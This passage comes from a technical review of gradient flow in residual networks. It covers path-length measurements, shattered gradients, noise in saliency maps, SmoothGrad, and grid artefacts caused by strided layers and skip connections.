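Veit and colleagues also tried training without the long paths. For each mini-batch they drew 23 of the 54 blocks at random and trained only those, so path lengths centred on 11.5 branches. The resulting network's test error of 5.96% was not statistically significantly different from the full model's 6.10%. They concluded that training does not need the long paths.

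That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Leaving out blocks changes the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so the experiment shows that a 54-block network can learn when only 23 of its blocks are used at a time. It did not test removing only the gradient along long paths while the whole network ran forward. Randomly dropping blocks is also a training method called stochastic depth, and its regularising effect could offset some harm from losing the long paths.

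### Norms of paths do not add

Veit and colleagues' totals are sums of norms, but the gradient is a sum of vectors. If the vectors point in different directions, the gradient's norm is smaller than the sum of their norms, and can be much smaller. In the earlier one-unit example with 50 branch derivatives of −0.1, the absolute values of the terms add up to $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, but the terms add up to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. The negative terms from paths of odd length cancel nearly all of the positive terms from paths of even length.

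Such cancellation must be extensive in the 54-block network if the factor of 0.25 is about right. If every path's gradient pointed the same way, the total gradient would grow by a factor of $1.25^{54}$, about 170,000, on its way back through the blocks, and the network would hardly have trained.

A more plausible assumption is that the paths contribute gradients in unrelated directions, which is roughly true on average when the weights are random and independent. The squares of the norms then add, so a path of length $k$ has weight $r^{2k}$ instead of $r^k$, and the gradient grows only about fivefold over the 54 blocks. The table compares the two ways of adding.

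| Factor per branch, $r$ | Mean length if norms add | Share of all-skip path | Mean length if squared norms add | Share of all-skip path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 0.000006 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | $3\times10^{-10}$ | 10.8 | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 27.0 | $6\times10^{-17}$ | 27.0 | $6\times10^{-17}$ |

At $r = 0.25$, adding squared norms instead of norms lowers the mean path length from 10.8 branches to 3.2 and raises the all-skip path's share from 6 in a million to 4%. Both results are compatible with the norms that Veit and colleagues measured. Long paths contribute little in both cases, and even less if squares add, but the figure of 10 to 34 layers depends on adding norms.

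Training can also make the gradients along different paths systematically oppose one another, in which case neither sum describes the gradient well. Such cancellation is a known problem for gradient-based attribution in language models. Measuring it in a convolutional network would require the directions of the path gradients, which Veit and colleagues did not report.

### Other networks and other measures of depth

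Wu and colleagues repeated the sampling experiment on several networks, dividing each gradient norm by the number of images in the batch. ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 on ImageNet, all had much smaller gradients on long paths than on short ones. The exception was their own network of 17 wide blocks, whose gradients were more similar in size across path lengths. It was also the most accurate network they tested, with a top-1 error of 19.2% on ImageNet, against 21.8% for ResNet-152.

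They chose 17 blocks because that was the upper end of the range that Veit and colleagues found. They defined the effective depth of a network as the number of blocks a gradient can pass through before it vanishes, and called a network over-deepened if it has more blocks than that. In such a network, a late block still receives gradient but sends almost none through its own branch to the early blocks. The late block therefore trains on features that the early blocks have not adapted for it. In the 17-block network, if $r$ were close to 1, the gradient would be spread over path lengths in proportion to the number of paths of each length, with a mean of 8.5 branches. Short paths would then have no particular advantage, so skip connections alone do not guarantee that short paths dominate.

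*The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) gives figures for shallower networks. It defines effective depth as the average number of layers on a path, first with all paths counted equally and then with each path weighted by the norm of its gradient. The two values are 26.0 and 21.8 layers for ResNet-50, 18.0 and 15.1 for ResNet-34, and 10.0 and 8.3 for ResNet-18. Weighting by the gradient shortens the average path by about a sixth. (The paper gives the ratio for ResNet-50 as 0.388, but 21.8 divided by 26.0 is 0.84.) In the network that Veit and colleagues studied, the corresponding reduction is from 27 branches to about 11.

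The binomial formula converts these averages into a factor per branch. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks of two layers, plus two layers that every path shares. An average of 15.1 layers therefore corresponds to 6.55 branches, so $p = 0.41$ and $r = 0.69$. The same calculation gives 0.70 for ResNet-50 and 0.65 for ResNet-18, far above the 0.25 that fits the 54-block network. Some of this difference may come from depth, but the networks were also trained very differently. Fischer and Pitts's networks classify only 70% to 76% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Veit and colleagues' network reached about 94%. Fischer and Pitts also found that effective depth (correlation 0.93) predicted the accuracy of their eight models no better than the number of layers (0.94).

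Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) hypothesized in *Multi-Residual Networks* that the effective paths lengthen more slowly than the network does. This requires the factor $r$ to shrink as blocks are added, because with a constant $r$ the mean length, $Lp$, would double whenever the number of blocks doubled. The small branch outputs that He and colleagues observed in deeper networks suggest that $r$ does shrink.

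Abdi and Nahavandi tested the hypothesis only by measuring accuracy. They put several residual branches side by side in each block and compared these networks with deeper ones that had the same number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, a 30-layer network with four branches per block had an error of 5.89%, against 6.02% for an ordinary 110-layer network. When both networks had far fewer parameters, the deeper one had the lower error, with 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer network against 9.28% for an 8-layer network with four branches per block. These results show that width can replace much of the depth in a large network, but not which paths carried the gradient.

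A designer can control path length directly by scaling the branches. Dherin and Munn found that networks without normalisation train stably at great depth if each branch is multiplied by $1/L$, but that factors nearer to $1/\sqrt{L}$ give higher test accuracy. If a network has 100 blocks, its unscaled branches would preserve the norm of a gradient, and norms add, then the average path is about 1 branch long with a factor of 1/100 and about 9 with a factor of 1/10. Accuracy is evidently not highest when the gradient is kept on the shortest possible paths.

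Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, asked whether a mixture of path lengths is useful in itself, apart from any help it gives to training. They measured depth as the average number of nonlinear units on a path, without taking gradients into account. They took a trained 23-layer network with no skip connections around its nonlinear layers and trained it further with a penalty on nonlinearity, so that many of its ReLUs gradually became linear. In one version the ReLUs changed channel by channel, so a layer could contain both linear and nonlinear channels, which produced paths of many different lengths. In the other version all the ReLUs in a layer changed together, so all paths remained equal in length.

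On ImageNet, the two versions were about equally accurate until the average path had fewer than 12 nonlinear units. Below that, the network with mixed lengths was more accurate, and its lead grew as the networks became shallower. In the experiment that started from a 56-layer ResNet, the lead almost disappeared when the average path had more than 4 nonlinear units. Differences in trainability are an unlikely cause because both versions came from the same fully trained network, although networks trained from scratch might behave differently. A mixed network has both shorter and longer paths than a uniform network with the same average, so the experiment cannot establish which paths help. It is still evidence against treating the long ones as useless merely because they carry little gradient.

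### What this means for an input gradient

Backpropagation sums over all the paths, so the derivative is correct even when short paths dominate. Each path's share depends on how the network is written, not just on the function it computes. Rewriting the toy network from the first section without its skip connection removes the path of length 0 and changes every share, but leaves the input gradient the same. Rewriting a larger network this way can require wider layers. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand prove that ordinary layers of the same width cannot reproduce every residual block, and the replacement they construct for a single block needs twice the width.

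The measurements also suggest that most of a residual network's saliency map does not come from the skip connections alone. In designs that leave the skip connection clear, the gradient along the all-skip path depends on the image only through the few ReLUs outside the blocks. A map made of this term alone would give very little information about why the network produced its answer. With $r = 0.25$, the term accounts for 6 in a million of the summed norms or 4% of the summed squares. It could make up most of the gradient only if the branches were much weaker, such as those in the table's first row.

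Path length affects which pixels can influence a given feature. A branch with two 3×3 convolutions spreads the gradient by two positions in each direction, so at constant resolution a path through $k$ branches connects one position in a late feature map to a square $4k + 1$ positions wide in an early one. Three branches give a 13×13 square and eleven give 45×45. If the shorter estimate of path length is right, most of the gradient from each late position stays close to that position within a stage. The spread in pixels is larger between stages, where the feature maps shrink.

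A path's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the computation. A branch that has saturated, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ does above $x = 1$, can add to the score while the gradient through it is 0. A branch can also determine which later ReLUs are on, as $f_1$ did in the two-block example, and so affect the gradient on paths that do not include it. In the deletion experiment, removing ten branches takes away 89% of the summed path norms with $r = 0.25$, but accuracy fell only from about 94% to about 80%, which suggests that the two shares can be far apart. A saliency map can therefore miss long-path computation that the prediction depends on, although saturated units cause the same failure in plain networks.

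Researchers have also found that gradients weighted towards the skip connections transfer better between networks, which may mean that the shorter paths carry more of what networks have in common.

Finally, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient of the training loss over random batches of images, not the gradient of a class score for a single image. Branches that are nearly inactive on most images may matter a great deal for a particular one, and the gradient norms don't show which pixels a path highlights. Their sampling procedure would work equally well with a single image and a class score.

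## 2017 onwards: why gradients get noisier with depth, and how much skip connections help

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient each path carries, but not how the gradient changes between inputs. If two nearly identical images have unrelated gradients, a saliency map for one of them is a poor guide to how the network behaves around it. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) found that this happens in deep plain networks with random weights, and that it develops much more slowly with depth when the network has skip connections. The paper calls such gradients shattered because their values at nearby inputs vary almost like white noise, a series of independent random values.

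### From a random walk to white noise

The simplest network in the paper takes one number $x$ and returns one number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The paper reports its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, each unit turns on when $x$ passes its threshold, and the derivative is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on. Moving $x$ to the right adds one random weight at a time, so the derivative follows a random walk. Neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives because they share most of the terms in that sum.

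With 24 layers, the derivative jumped so much between neighbouring inputs that its graph looked like white noise. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network was less noisy than that, but noisier than a shallow network's. The weight matrices $W_l$ are the same for every input, so the jumps come from the ReLU masks $M_l$, which record which units are on. Each extra layer adds another mask that can differ between two inputs.

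### Counting the routes that two inputs share

Take a plain network with $L$ layers of $N$ units, whose weights are independent with mean 0 and variance $2/N$. The derivative of its output is a sum over routes, where a route picks one unit in each layer. (A path, by contrast, only chooses between skip connections and branches.) A route contributes the product of its $L$ weights if all its units are on, and nothing otherwise. Products for different routes are uncorrelated, so the covariance of the gradients at two inputs depends only on the routes that are on for both:

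$$\text{covariance} = (\text{number of shared routes})\times\left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L .$$

Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each input turns on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs in a pair. Each input then has $(N/2)^L$ active routes, which gives a variance of 1. The two inputs share $(N/4)^L$ of these routes, which gives a covariance of $1/2^L$. Since the variance is 1, the correlation is also $1/2^L$, so it halves with every layer.

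In a residual network, the skip connection contributes the same amount to the gradient at every input. A block with one layer doubles the gradient's variance (1 from the skip connection and 1 from the branch) but multiplies the covariance between gradients at different inputs by only $1 + \tfrac12$. The correlation therefore falls to three quarters of its previous value at each block, which is slower than without skip connections but still exponential.

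Batch normalisation changes the kind of decay. As in the earlier calculation for normalised branches, it divides the branch of block $l$ by about $\sqrt{l}$. The block then multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/l$ and the covariance by $1 + 1/(2l)$, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{1}{L}\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{2l}\right)\approx\frac{1.13}{\sqrt{L}} .$$

The table compares the rates. I­ts last row multiplies every branch by 0.1, a scaling that other researchers had already used to stabilise training.

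| Network | Correlation at 10 layers | At 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | $9\times10^{-16}$ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 0.056 | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Residual, batch normalisation | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, branches × 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Without normalisation, 50 residual layers leave about as little correlation between gradients at different inputs as 21 plain layers do. Weak residual branches preserve the most correlation. If each branch in a network of $L$ layers supplies only $1/L$ of the variance, the correlation stays near 0.61 at any depth, but each layer then changes its input very little.

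The $1/2^L$ result depends on the assumption about the masks. In simulations of random networks with 100 units per layer, that assumption held on average only with batch normalisation. Without normalisation, the share of units that were on for both inputs rose with depth, and by layer 50 of a plain network the units were either always on or always off. Such a network is nearly linear, so its gradients should vary much less than $1/2^L$ implies.

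Two unrelated inputs would also both activate a quarter of the units by chance, and nearby inputs share more. Suppose that 90% of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other. Extending the paper's counting to this case gives a plain network a gradient correlation of 0.35 at 10 layers and 0.005 at 50, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 for a residual network with batch normalisation.

### Measurements from 2 to 50 layers

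Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the autocorrelation of the derivative in the one-input networks, which is how strongly the derivative at one input predicts the derivative some distance away. In shallow plain networks, the autocorrelation declined gradually with distance, as it does for a random walk. In 50-layer plain networks, it was indistinguishable from that of white noise. Some correlation remained in a 50-layer residual network, and its autocorrelation resembled that of a random walk when the residual branches were scaled down.

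For a test on images, they built convolutional networks of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers for CIFAR-10. Both the plain and the residual versions had batch normalisation, and the residual ones had a skip connection around every two layers. They collected the input gradients of a mini-batch as the columns of a matrix $\Delta$ and computed its effective rank,

$$r(\Delta)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Delta^{\top}\Delta)}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2},$$

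where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value. This is 1 if all the gradients lie along one line, and equals the number of images if they are perpendicular and equally long. Relative to the effective rank of a matrix of random numbers, it rose much faster with depth in the plain networks, and scaling down the residual branches slowed the rise. (The loss of rank described earlier concerns the gradients of different scores at a single input, so the two results do not conflict.)

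A training experiment supports the same explanation. It paired each ReLU with a mirrored one and gave the two opposite weights, so that at the start $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$ and the whole network was linear, with the same gradient everywhere. Networks initialised this way trained about as well without skip connections as residual networks did, at depths up to 198 layers, whereas an ordinary 198-layer plain network did worse than a linear classifier. Shattering therefore seems to account for much of the difficulty of training deep plain networks.

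On this measure, skip connections make input gradients more structured than those of an equally deep plain network. This is evidence against the claim that skip connections spoil saliency maps.

### Similar gradients can still make speckled maps

All these gradients came from networks at initialisation, but explanations are computed for trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but did not measure it.

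Correlation across inputs also differs from smoothness across the pixels of one map. A linear classifier with random weights, $S(x) = w\cdot x$, has the same input gradient $w$ for every image, so its gradients are perfectly correlated across inputs, but its saliency map is pure noise. High correlation between different images is also not always desirable, because the gradients for a photograph of a dog and one of a ship should differ if they reflect what the network used in each.

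In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) conjectured that essentially meaningless local fluctuations in the derivative cause the speckle in saliency maps. They added noise to a photograph, too little for a person to see, and followed the derivative with respect to one pixel along the line between the two versions. The derivative fluctuated strongly even though the classifier was right all the way along.

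If so, skip connections should make the maps cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues did not test this, and their main classifier, Inception v3, has no residual connections. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really matter to the network's output.

### Irrelevant features

Researchers have proposed several causes of noisy maps besides strided layers, which are associated with regular grids. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argued that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If a background feature has a positive value, it passes through the ReLU, and the gradient passes back through the same unit.

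Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10×10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals, but its saliency maps were not zero on the patch. They concluded that saliency maps can be inaccurate. However, because the patch never changed, training did not push the network to ignore it. The class scores may have depended on the patch even though it was useless for telling the classes apart, in which case the derivative was correct.

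As further evidence, they blocked activations inside a network, using 100 images in which they had marked the object. Blocking activations at the object's position reduced the correct class's lead more than blocking those in the background. Yet when they compared the feature maps by eye, object and background features seemed to be retained to a similar degree. In Inception V4, background gradients were relatively small in late layers and grew on the way back to the input, which they attributed to repeated multiplication. The identity term in a skip connection might limit that growth, but they did not compare residual networks with plain ones.

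### Noise left over from initialisation

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can produce very different maps for the same image. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a network from different random weights and computed the mean and standard deviation of their maps at every pixel. They divided the norm of the mean by the norm of the standard deviation to get a signal-to-noise ratio. Pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18, because noise does not cancel completely when averaged over 30 networks. Each cell in the table gives the ratio for CIFAR-10 and then for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

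| Explanation | VGG-19 (plain) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0.82 / 1.37 | 1.59 / 2.36 | 1.37 / 3.17 |

For the input gradient, the noise exceeds the signal in every network. A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 means that the maps of two ResNet-18s have a cosine similarity of about 0.25. When the initial weights were fixed and only the rest of the training varied, the ratio for ResNet-18 rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the order of the training images and other random choices also contribute to the noise.

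This is the only one of the three studies of rival causes that compares standard residual and plain architectures after training, and it gives limited support to the idea that skip connections reduce gradient noise. ResNet-18 and VGG-19 have similar depths. ResNet-18's gradients were less noisy than VGG-19's on CIFAR-10 and equally noisy on Imagenette, where VGG-19 also had a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. ResNet-101's gradients were noisier than ResNet-18's but matched those of the much shallower VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, as one might expect if skip connections slow the growth of noise with depth but don't stop it.

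The architectures also differ in ways other than skip connections. The residual networks have a clear advantage in Grad-CAM at the late layer, where the backward pass crosses no skip connection, so the identity term cannot explain this advantage. VGG-19 has several fully connected layers after its last convolution, whereas a ResNet has only averaging and one linear layer. Woerl and colleagues ran a separate experiment with one to four convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but did not vary skip connections. They found that width raised the ratio while depth and nonlinearity lowered it.

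Each map can be the exact derivative of its own network, so this noise is not an error in any individual map. The variation matters when someone uses a map to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample indicate a poor prognosis. Averaging the maps from 30 independently trained networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, but the averaged map describes what those networks have in common and may not explain any of them well.

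### High frequencies from ReLU

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) attributes the graininess to ReLU itself. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and differentiating it multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, which amplifies the fastest waves most. The kink in a ReLU adds high frequencies to the function, and the paper argues that for images these also appear as fine detail in the saliency map. The argument relies on an approximation of very wide networks.

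To test this, they trained plain convolutional networks with either ReLU or softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and measured the expected frequency of each map, which is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their strength. On Imagenette, softplus lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202 in the paper's units. For a fair comparison, they stopped training these five-layer networks at 60% validation accuracy. When they let training continue, the softplus networks ended with lower accuracy.

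Smoothing the activation function does not remove every kind of noise. In Woerl and colleagues' experiment, the VGG-19 networks with softplus still gave very different maps when initialised differently.

Mehrpanah and colleagues left skip connections out of their main experiments to isolate the effect of ReLU, but compared networks with and without them in an appendix. Skip connections slightly increased the share of high frequencies in the maps. Batch normalisation increased it much more, and depth made little difference. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that this effect of skip connections is hard to reconcile with the finding that they reduce gradient noise.

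The two results can both be true, since one concerns gradients at different inputs before training and the other concerns neighbouring pixels after training. Short paths also spread the gradient over fewer neighbouring positions, which might make a map slightly grainier, though nobody tested this explanation. The appendix experiment used small networks and a single dataset, but it tests visible noise more directly, and it suggests that skip connections have only a small effect on it. A standard ResNet also has batch normalisation, so a grainy map from one is weak evidence that skip connections cause the graininess.

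### What averaging over perturbed inputs repairs

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla S(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. The maps looked cleaner, but the authors judged them only by eye.

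As the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad's average approaches the gradient of a different function, the score averaged over noisy copies of the image. In the toy network from the first section, $S = x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the ReLU is off at (1, 2) and the gradient is (1, 0). When noise of standard deviation 1 is added to each input, the ReLU is on in about 24% of the samples, so SmoothGrad gives (1.72, −0.72).

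Unlike the ordinary gradient, the new value for $x_2$ reflects that lowering $x_2$ far enough would raise the score. However, it is wrong for small changes in $x_2$, which do not affect the score. The averaging can also remove rapid variation that the network uses.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the loss of faithfulness as an "explanation gap", the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the raw gradient. In the plain ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. This measure defines the raw gradient as perfectly faithful. Guided backpropagation has a smaller gap (0.090), even though Adebayo and colleagues had found that it hardly responds to randomised weights. The gap therefore measures how much smoothing alters a map, but not whether the new map is better or worse at predicting the effect of real changes.

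Other tests of SmoothGrad gave different results. Kim and colleagues blanked out the highest-ranked pixels in the CIFAR-10 images and trained new networks on the altered images, so that the networks had seen blanked pixels in training. A better ranking should lower the new networks' accuracy more. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.554 for SmoothGrad, 0.557 for the raw gradient and 0.556 for a random ranking, so smoothing made almost no difference. However, this test measures how useful the pixels are for classification, and the original network may have used different ones.

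The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work from 2020 in which smoothing made gradient attributions less faithful. But in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), a method that combines SmoothGrad with integrated gradients was among the most faithful and stable. That combination also addresses saturated units, so smoothing may not be the only reason for the result. SmoothGrad can also add noise of its own because some of the perturbed values fall outside the valid range of the data, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out.

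If skip connections keep the gradients at nearby inputs similar, averaging them should change a residual network's map less than a plain one's. Mehrpanah and colleagues' results fit this prediction. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about 27% in the plain network, but by only 6% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and by less than 1% in a vision transformer, which also has residual connections. The networks also differ in training data, depth and normalisation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the skip connections.

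## 2018 onwards: whether skip connections cause the grid patterns in ResNet saliency maps

Some ResNet saliency maps show a regular grid, distinct from the irregular speckle of noisy gradients. In 2018 Nie and colleagues conjectured that skip connections cause it. Later work points mainly to the ResNet layers that shrink a feature map by moving their filter two positions at a time. Skip connections may still help preserve the grid as the gradient passes back to the image.

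### A conjecture based on one image

Nie and colleagues mostly study guided backpropagation on VGG-16, which has no skip connections. They argue that the method largely reconstructs the input image and reveals little about the classification. In an appendix, they apply three methods to ResNet-50: the input gradient, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, an older method that passes a gradient back through a ReLU whenever the gradient is positive, even if the unit is off. They used one picture, labelled "tabby", and ran the network with random weights and then with trained ones.

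The ResNet maps looked much like those from VGG-16, except for "some additional grid-like textures". The researchers had already shown that a network's structure strongly affects these maps, so they suspected that skip connections caused the textures. They left a rigorous analysis to future work.

The grid also appeared with random weights, so training cannot be its only cause. But ResNet-50 differs from VGG-16 in many ways besides its skip connections, including its depth, batch normalisation, larger first-layer filters and the way it shrinks feature maps. Nie and colleagues did not vary any of these separately, and they did not report how strong the grid was or how far apart its lines were. VGG-16 also produced its own textures under DeconvNet, which they suggested were caused by max-pooling.

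An identity shortcut is unlikely to create a grid, because it copies every position in the same way. A convolution with a stride of 1 also applies the same filter everywhere, so a network built only from these parts and ReLUs treats all positions alike, except near the borders. Its gradient can still be irregular, but nothing in the architecture favours every second row. A regular grid needs a layer that treats alternate positions differently, and in a ResNet those are the layers with a stride of 2.

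### What a stride of 2 does to the gradient

A 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2 centres its filter on every second row and column, say the even-numbered ones. Suppose that all its weights are 1 and that the gradient arriving from the layer above is 1 everywhere. The gradient at an input position is then the number of filter placements that cover it. One placement covers a position in an even row and an even column, two cover a position that is odd in one direction, and four cover a position that is odd in both. The gradient therefore repeats the values 1, 2, 2 and 4 across the map, even though all the weights are equal.

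The block that contains this convolution usually also has a 1×1 projection shortcut, which reads only the positions whose row and column are both even. With a weight of 1, the shortcut adds 1 at those positions. The values become 2, 2, 2 and 4, which are more uniform than before, so the skip connection weakens the grid in this example.

With random weights it can do the opposite. The squared gradients from the two routes then add on average. Suppose each route delivers 9 units of squared gradient to every group of four positions. The branch spreads them as 1, 2, 2 and 4, while the shortcut puts all 9 on the first position.

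| Input position | 3×3 branch alone, weights 1 | With 1×1 shortcut, weights 1 | With 1×1 shortcut, random weights (squared gradient) | 1×1 stride in both routes, weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even row, even column | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Even row, odd column | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Odd row, even column | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Odd row, odd column | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the few ResNet blocks with a projection shortcut, the two possible causes of the grid pattern overlap, because the shortcut is both a skip connection and a strided layer. Whether the shortcut strengthens or weakens the grid depends on the learned weights.

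The last column describes the original bottleneck block, the kind of block that ResNet-50 uses. Its branch consists of a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution, and the first of these has the stride. The branch and the shortcut then read the same quarter of the positions, and the other three quarters receive no gradient at all. This is the most severe grid in the table, and it is faithful. The block does not read those positions, so no change to them, however large, could alter its output. (The widely used version in the torchvision library moves the stride to the 3×3 convolution, which reads every position.)

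Earlier convolutions spread the gradient before it reaches the pixels, so no pixel needs to have a gradient of zero. The spacing of a grid at the pixels would still indicate which layer it came from. For an image 224 pixels wide, a ResNet halves the width five times. A grid from the first convolution would repeat every 2 pixels, one from the max-pooling layer every 4, and those from the three later reductions every 8, 16 and 32. An identity shortcut doesn't change the width, so it would not introduce a grid spacing of its own.

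### How skip connections could preserve a grid

Once a strided layer has created a grid, convolutions with positive weights in the blocks below smooth it by mixing neighbouring positions, while identity shortcuts copy it. The following calculation is derived from simplified blocks and is not a published measurement.

Let the gradient alternate between $1 + c$ on one row and $1 - c$ on the next, so that $c$ is the contrast of the grid. Averaging over three neighbouring rows leaves the mean at 1 and changes $c$ to $-c/3$. Two such convolutions in succession change it to $c/9$. If a branch with two averaging convolutions contributes $b$ times as much gradient as the skip connection, the block multiplies the mean by $1 + b$ and the alternating part by $1 + b/9$. The contrast is therefore multiplied by

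$$\frac{1 + b/9}{1 + b}.$$

For a bottleneck block, which has only one 3×3 convolution, the numerator is $1 - b/3$. The table shows how much contrast remains after three blocks.

| Blocks | Two 3×3 convolutions per branch | One 3×3 convolution per branch |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.1% | 4% |
| Skip connections, $b = 1$ | 17% | 4% |
| Skip connections, $b = 0.25$ | 56% | 39% |

When the branches are weak, skip connections preserve a large part of a grid that a plain network would nearly erase. When the branch of a bottleneck block is as strong as its skip connection, skip connections make no difference, because the branch returns a reversed copy of the grid that cancels part of the original. The same arithmetic applies to expected squared gradients in a network with independent random weights. The effect of trained filters is harder to predict, because many detect edges and can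 increase the contrast between neighbouring rows.

A similar effect is known in the forward pass. *Dilated Residual Networks* (2017) studies networks that use dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the positions they read. These can leave a grid in the output activations when a feature map contains detail finer than the gaps. Adding blocks with smaller gaps at the end of the network did not entirely remove the grid, because the skip connections around the new blocks carried it past them. Removing those skip connections worked better. This supports the idea that skip connections carry grids along without creating them, though the evidence is from forward activations rather than backward gradients.

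### Grids without skip connections

If strided layers cause the grid, a plain network with strided layers should also show one. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) tested this in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, using a small classifier with four stride-2 3×3 convolutions and no skip connections. When they sent a constant gradient backward through the second convolution, it produced a checkerboard pattern.

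They removed it by inserting, before each strided convolution, a fixed layer that gives equal weight to all four positions in a 2×2 window. This works in the earlier example because every 2×2 window contains one position of each kind, so its counts add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 wherever the window lies. Any pattern that repeats every two positions becomes constant in the same way. The cancellation is exact only if the incoming gradient is constant, but it should be nearly complete where the gradient changes slowly.

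The new layer also improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all four networks that Kinoshita and Kiya trained. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to as much as 67.1% in the small classifier, from 81.2% to 86.2% in ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% in ResNet-101. They concluded that the checkerboard in the gradients had harmed training, but the layer also smooths the activations in the forward pass, which could explain the gain equally well. They did not examine saliency maps of the two ResNets.

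In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) found signs of the problem in ResNet-50 itself. For each layer, she multiplied the activations by their gradients, summed over the channels, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image. She then removed pixels in the order given by the map until the classification changed, and recorded how much of the image's signal she had removed.

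To find out how much of the effect came from artefacts, she repeated the test with saliency maps from other images. These maps contain no information about the image being tested, so the result depends mainly on the texture of the map. Maps with more fine detail change the classification sooner. In ResNet-50, the results changed in steps that matched the sizes of the feature maps, and they were worst at the last layer before each reduction in size. VGG-16 did not show these drops.

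Grabska-Barwińska suspected that shrinking the feature maps without pooling creates the artefacts. VGG-16 applies max-pooling before every reduction, whereas the ResNet-50 she used applies it only after the first layer and otherwise uses convolutions with a stride of 2. She recommended max-pooling for networks that people need to interpret.

One detail fits her explanation and the conjecture about skip connections equally well. The first layer, which is followed by max-pooling, was the only layer before a reduction in size that did not show a drop, and no skip connection spans that reduction. She listed skip connections among the factors that needed more detailed study.

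The drops were also local, with better results a few layers further back. If identity shortcuts copied the grid perfectly and the branches added nothing, the grid would be as strong at the start of a stage as at the end. The calculation with $b$ above instead predicts that it fades gradually. But the layers also differ in what they represent, so the comparison is only rough.

The artefacts made the maps from ResNet-50's lower layers less useful. Averaging the maps from the top two layers gave the best explanations, and adding lower layers made them slightly worse. In VGG-16, by contrast, averaging the maps from all layers except the input worked best.

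### Max-pooling as a further source

Other researchers have blamed max-pooling, which Grabska-Barwińska recommended. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks on chest X-rays. They disabled the max-pooling layer near the input because they found that it produced "unusable noisy saliency maps". They also replaced the first convolution (7×7, stride 2) with a 3×3 convolution of stride 1, because the larger filter gave less specific maps.

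Their networks kept all of their skip connections, so by their account something else caused the worst of the noise. But they did not publish the maps that led to these decisions, and they do not describe the noise as a grid. They still smoothed the final maps to remove variation between neighbouring pixels.

*Saliency strikes back* (2023) finds a checkerboard pattern in gradients after max-pooling. The gradients had more high-frequency power in networks with max-pooling than in networks with average pooling, and the paper identifies max-pooling as a primary source of the artefacts. It proposes removing them with a low-pass filter, which discards fine detail and keeps coarse structure, and choosing the cut-off for each architecture.

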